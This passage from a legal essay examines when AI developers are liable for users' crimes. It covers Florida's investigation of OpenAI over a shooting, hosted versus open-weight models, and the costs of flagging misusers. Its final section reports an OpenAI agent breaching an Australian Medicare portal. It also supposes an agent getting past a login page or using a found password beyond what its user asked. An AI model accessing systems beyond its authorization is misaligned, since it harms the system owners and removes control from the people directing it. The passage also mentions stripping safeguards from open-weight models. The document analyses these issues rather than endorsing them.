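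Both claims depend partly on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Under *Smith & Wesson*, silence rarely counts as aiding a crime unless the law separately requires a person to act. If OpenAI had no duty to warn, its silence adds little to the aiding claim, and the families must rely on what ChatGPT told the shooter. If it did have that duty, the families might win in negligence without proving that OpenAI took part in the crime.

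### The criminal investigation in Florida

Florida prosecutors have investigated OpenAI over a user's crime, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have charged the company or any of its employees. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, announced the investigation in April, after his staff had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. PBS called the investigation rare. Uthmeier said Ikner had asked about guns, ammunition and the best time to find people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

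Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, explains that under Florida law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Japanese law, by contrast, gives an accessory a lighter sentence.

The comparison with a person is less damaging to OpenAI than it sounds, because under Florida's standard jury instructions someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if he consciously intended it to take place. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busy would not be guilty unless she had realised what he was planning and meant to help. ChatGPT isn't a person, so prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had this intent. They have subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials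 on users' threats, its rules for reporting possible crimes to the police, and charts of its managers. These documents could show that OpenAI was careless, but they are unlikely to show that an employee intended the shooting to happen.

In September Uthmeier proposed a law to make prosecution easier. It would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that plays a part in a crime, including a company with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Penalties could include fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring, but his office had not released the full text when The Capitolist published *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Later that month, in the civil case,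 he asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

Uthmeier argues that AI "is not a silent tool", because it answers questions and guides someone through a plan (MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026)). This does distinguish AI from Winny, which gave every user the same functions and no advice. A law that based liability on practical control would also give companies a reason to improve safety settings that only they can change.

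The proposal seems to punish companies for their customers' crimes even if no one at the company was at fault. Civil law can hold companies liable without fault to compensate victims and encourage precautions, but a criminal conviction also implies blame. Including distributors would be harsher, because the operators of a website that hosts thousands of downloadable models may know nothing about how people use them. A narrower law could let Florida prosecute managers for recklessness if they learned of a serious risk and refused to take an affordable precaution, without making every unforeseen answer from a model a potential offence.

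### Hosted, open-weight and altered models

How much misuse a developer can know about or prevent depends on how it supplies the model. The table compares a chatbot on the developer's own servers, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and a downloaded model that someone retrains to write phishing messages and sells to fraudsters.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model altered for fraud |
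|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer can search conversations and connect them to accounts | The developer can count downloads but not read prompts | The seller knows what the model is for |
| Control | The developer can filter every request | The developer decides what the model learns before release | The seller decides which safeguards to remove |
| Warnings | The developer can enforce them by refusing requests | Users can ignore the licence terms | A warning against fraud would be a pretence |
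| Ability to stop | The developer can close accounts or withdraw the model | The developer can withhold later versions but not recall copies | The seller can stop selling, but buyers may keep copies |

The seller of the altered model would be liable on nearly any view. He has promoted the misuse, he knows that most of his customers will commit fraud, and he can prevent at least some of it by closing his shop. If prosecutors charged him as an accessory, they would still have to show that a customer used the model to commit fraud.

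The company that published the original model has a much weaker connection to the crime. It supplied a general tool, and someone else removed the safeguards and found the criminals. The case for holding the company liable would be stronger if it published a model knowing that the safeguards could be removed in an afternoon and that fraudsters were already removing them from the previous version. Even then, a court applying the Japanese test would consider what share of all the people who obtain the model are likely to misuse it, and most of them may be programmers and researchers.

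An open-weight developer has to take most of its precautions before release. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

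Moonshot's decision shows that publishing a model's parameters doesn't excuse a developer from thinking about misuse. The precaution can have a limited effect, though, since the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. Much of its remaining hacking score probably comes from skill at ordinary programming, which a developer could hardly remove without ruining the model. Users with the right data can also teach a model some of what its developer left out. A court should therefore give a developer credit for making some attacks harder, but it should also ask whether the developer tested the model's remaining hacking ability before publishing the parameters.

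A developer that hosts its model has the weakest excuse for doing nothing, because it can act on what it learns. If an employee reviews an account, reads a credible plan to rob a named person and leaves the account open, the company is in much the same position as the hardware seller who knows about the burglary. Kaneko could never have gained such knowledge through Winny itself.

### One misuser in every thousand

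Suppose a billion people use a hosted chatbot, and 0.1 percent of them use it for fraud, hacking or threats. That is a million people, about eight times as many as Otani's evidence suggested were infringing copyright with Winny, but they are surely exceptional as a share of users. Under the Japanese test, the company would therefore be safe from liability unless it knew of a specific plan. It would be less safe on Yano's reading, which also considers the number of misusers.

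Neither the number nor the share measures how serious the misuse is. A million people sending dishonest advertisements do less harm than a thousand people planning murders, and a sensible rule would require much more effort to stop the murders.

The company could look for specific plans. Suppose its detection software flags 95 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 950,000 misusers and 9,990,000 innocent people, so about 91 percent of the flagged accounts would be innocent. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each account, the company needs about 456 reviewers working 2,000 hours a year. A large company can afford that, but its reviewers would be reading the private conversations of almost ten million innocent people.

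Telling the police about every flagged account would be worse. If 1,000 of the misusers are planning violence and the software catches 950 of them, only about one flagged account in 11,500 belongs to someone planning violence. The police could not investigate so many reports, and officers would visit some innocent users because they were writing crime novels.

These figures support OpenAI's argument against a general duty to warn, but they don't justify rejecting every duty. Software that looks only for explicit threats against real people would flag far fewer accounts, and employees could review those first. In her suit, the widow asks for similar safeguards, which would tell someone when the police may need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. Ikner's questions might not have triggered such a system, because he may never have stated his intention.

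### Safeguards as evidence of care or knowledge

OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests and suggested seeing a professional more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny. The company also disputes that updates in late 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. The numbers are good evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time.

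The families can use the same numbers against OpenAI. If its software flagged one person's requests as objectionable 1,800 times, they can ask why nobody looked at the account. The judges in the Winny case disagreed in a similar way about Kaneko's warnings.

A refusal is better evidence of care than a warning because it withholds the help, but it is weaker evidence of what any person knew. Kaneko wrote his warnings himself, so he must have thought about infringement. Software can refuse a request without alerting an employee, and many refused requests have innocent explanations. In a negligence case, however, the families need only prove what OpenAI should have noticed, and 1,800 refusals to one user might be enough to prompt a reasonable company to look into that user's requests.

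Reports on misuse raise the same difficulty. If an AI company reports that it has closed 10,000 accounts for fraud, the report proves that the company knew about the fraud and acted. On Otani's reasoning, a prosecutor might argue that the company knew of the danger and accepted it by staying in business, but that would reward a competitor that never looked for fraud. Courts can avoid this by asking what the company did with the information. If it went on to improve its filters, that suggests it took care. If it instead found a cheap way to stop a common fraud but shelved it to avoid losing paying customers, the report would help to prove that it accepted the harm.

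American evidence law already protects some safety work. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, and most states have similar rules. For example, the families of people who died before OpenAI introduced extra protections for teenagers in August 2026 could not use those protections as an admission that ChatGPT had been unsafe. They could still use them to show that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI denied it. The rule doesn't cover refusals, internal warnings or misuse reports from before the injury, the records most likely to show what the company knew.

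### Agents that nobody told to do harm

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for example by visiting websites and running programs. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

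If a user orders an agent to break into a government database, the user is the principal offender, as he would be if he had used any other tool. But if he asks it to collect public statistics on doctors' fees, and it gets past a login page to reach more complete figures, he did not intend a break-in. The law does not treat the agent as a person who can commit one either. Nobody can be an accessory without a principal offender, so the developer cannot be one, even if it knows how often such things happen.

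Prosecutors would have to look for someone who committed an offence directly. Laws against unauthorised access generally require intent, which would clear a user or developer who didn't expect the breach. But if an engineer saw an agent break into one site after another and left it running, a Japanese court could find that he was aware of the further break-ins and accepted them. That is the ordinary test for intent in Japan, and it doesn't depend on the law of accessories.

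The victim has more options under civil law. Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, the victim could claim that the developer was negligent in testing the agent, giving it unrestricted internet access or failing to monitor it. None of these claims requires wrongdoing by another person. If the law requires notice of a breach, reporting it late can be a separate wrong, because the people who delayed chose to do so even if they did not expect the agent's action.

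Negligence law may still leave victims without compensation, since a careful developer can release an agent that does something nobody predicted. One solution is strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful, as a tiger's keeper does if the animal escapes. Supporters can argue that the company profits from the agent, knows it best and can buy insurance, while the owner of a hacked website never agreed to the risk. Opponents can reply that an agent is far more useful than a tiger, and that companies might withhold useful agents or sell them only to large customers. Strict liability would also be harsh on an open-weight developer if someone else had removed the safeguards and connected the model to the internet.

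The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest when the developer runs the agent on its own servers and can stop it. Even then, the user may deserve part of the blame. If the agent had asked permission before using a password it found, and the user had told it to stop asking and carry on, a court could reasonably make the user pay some of the damages.
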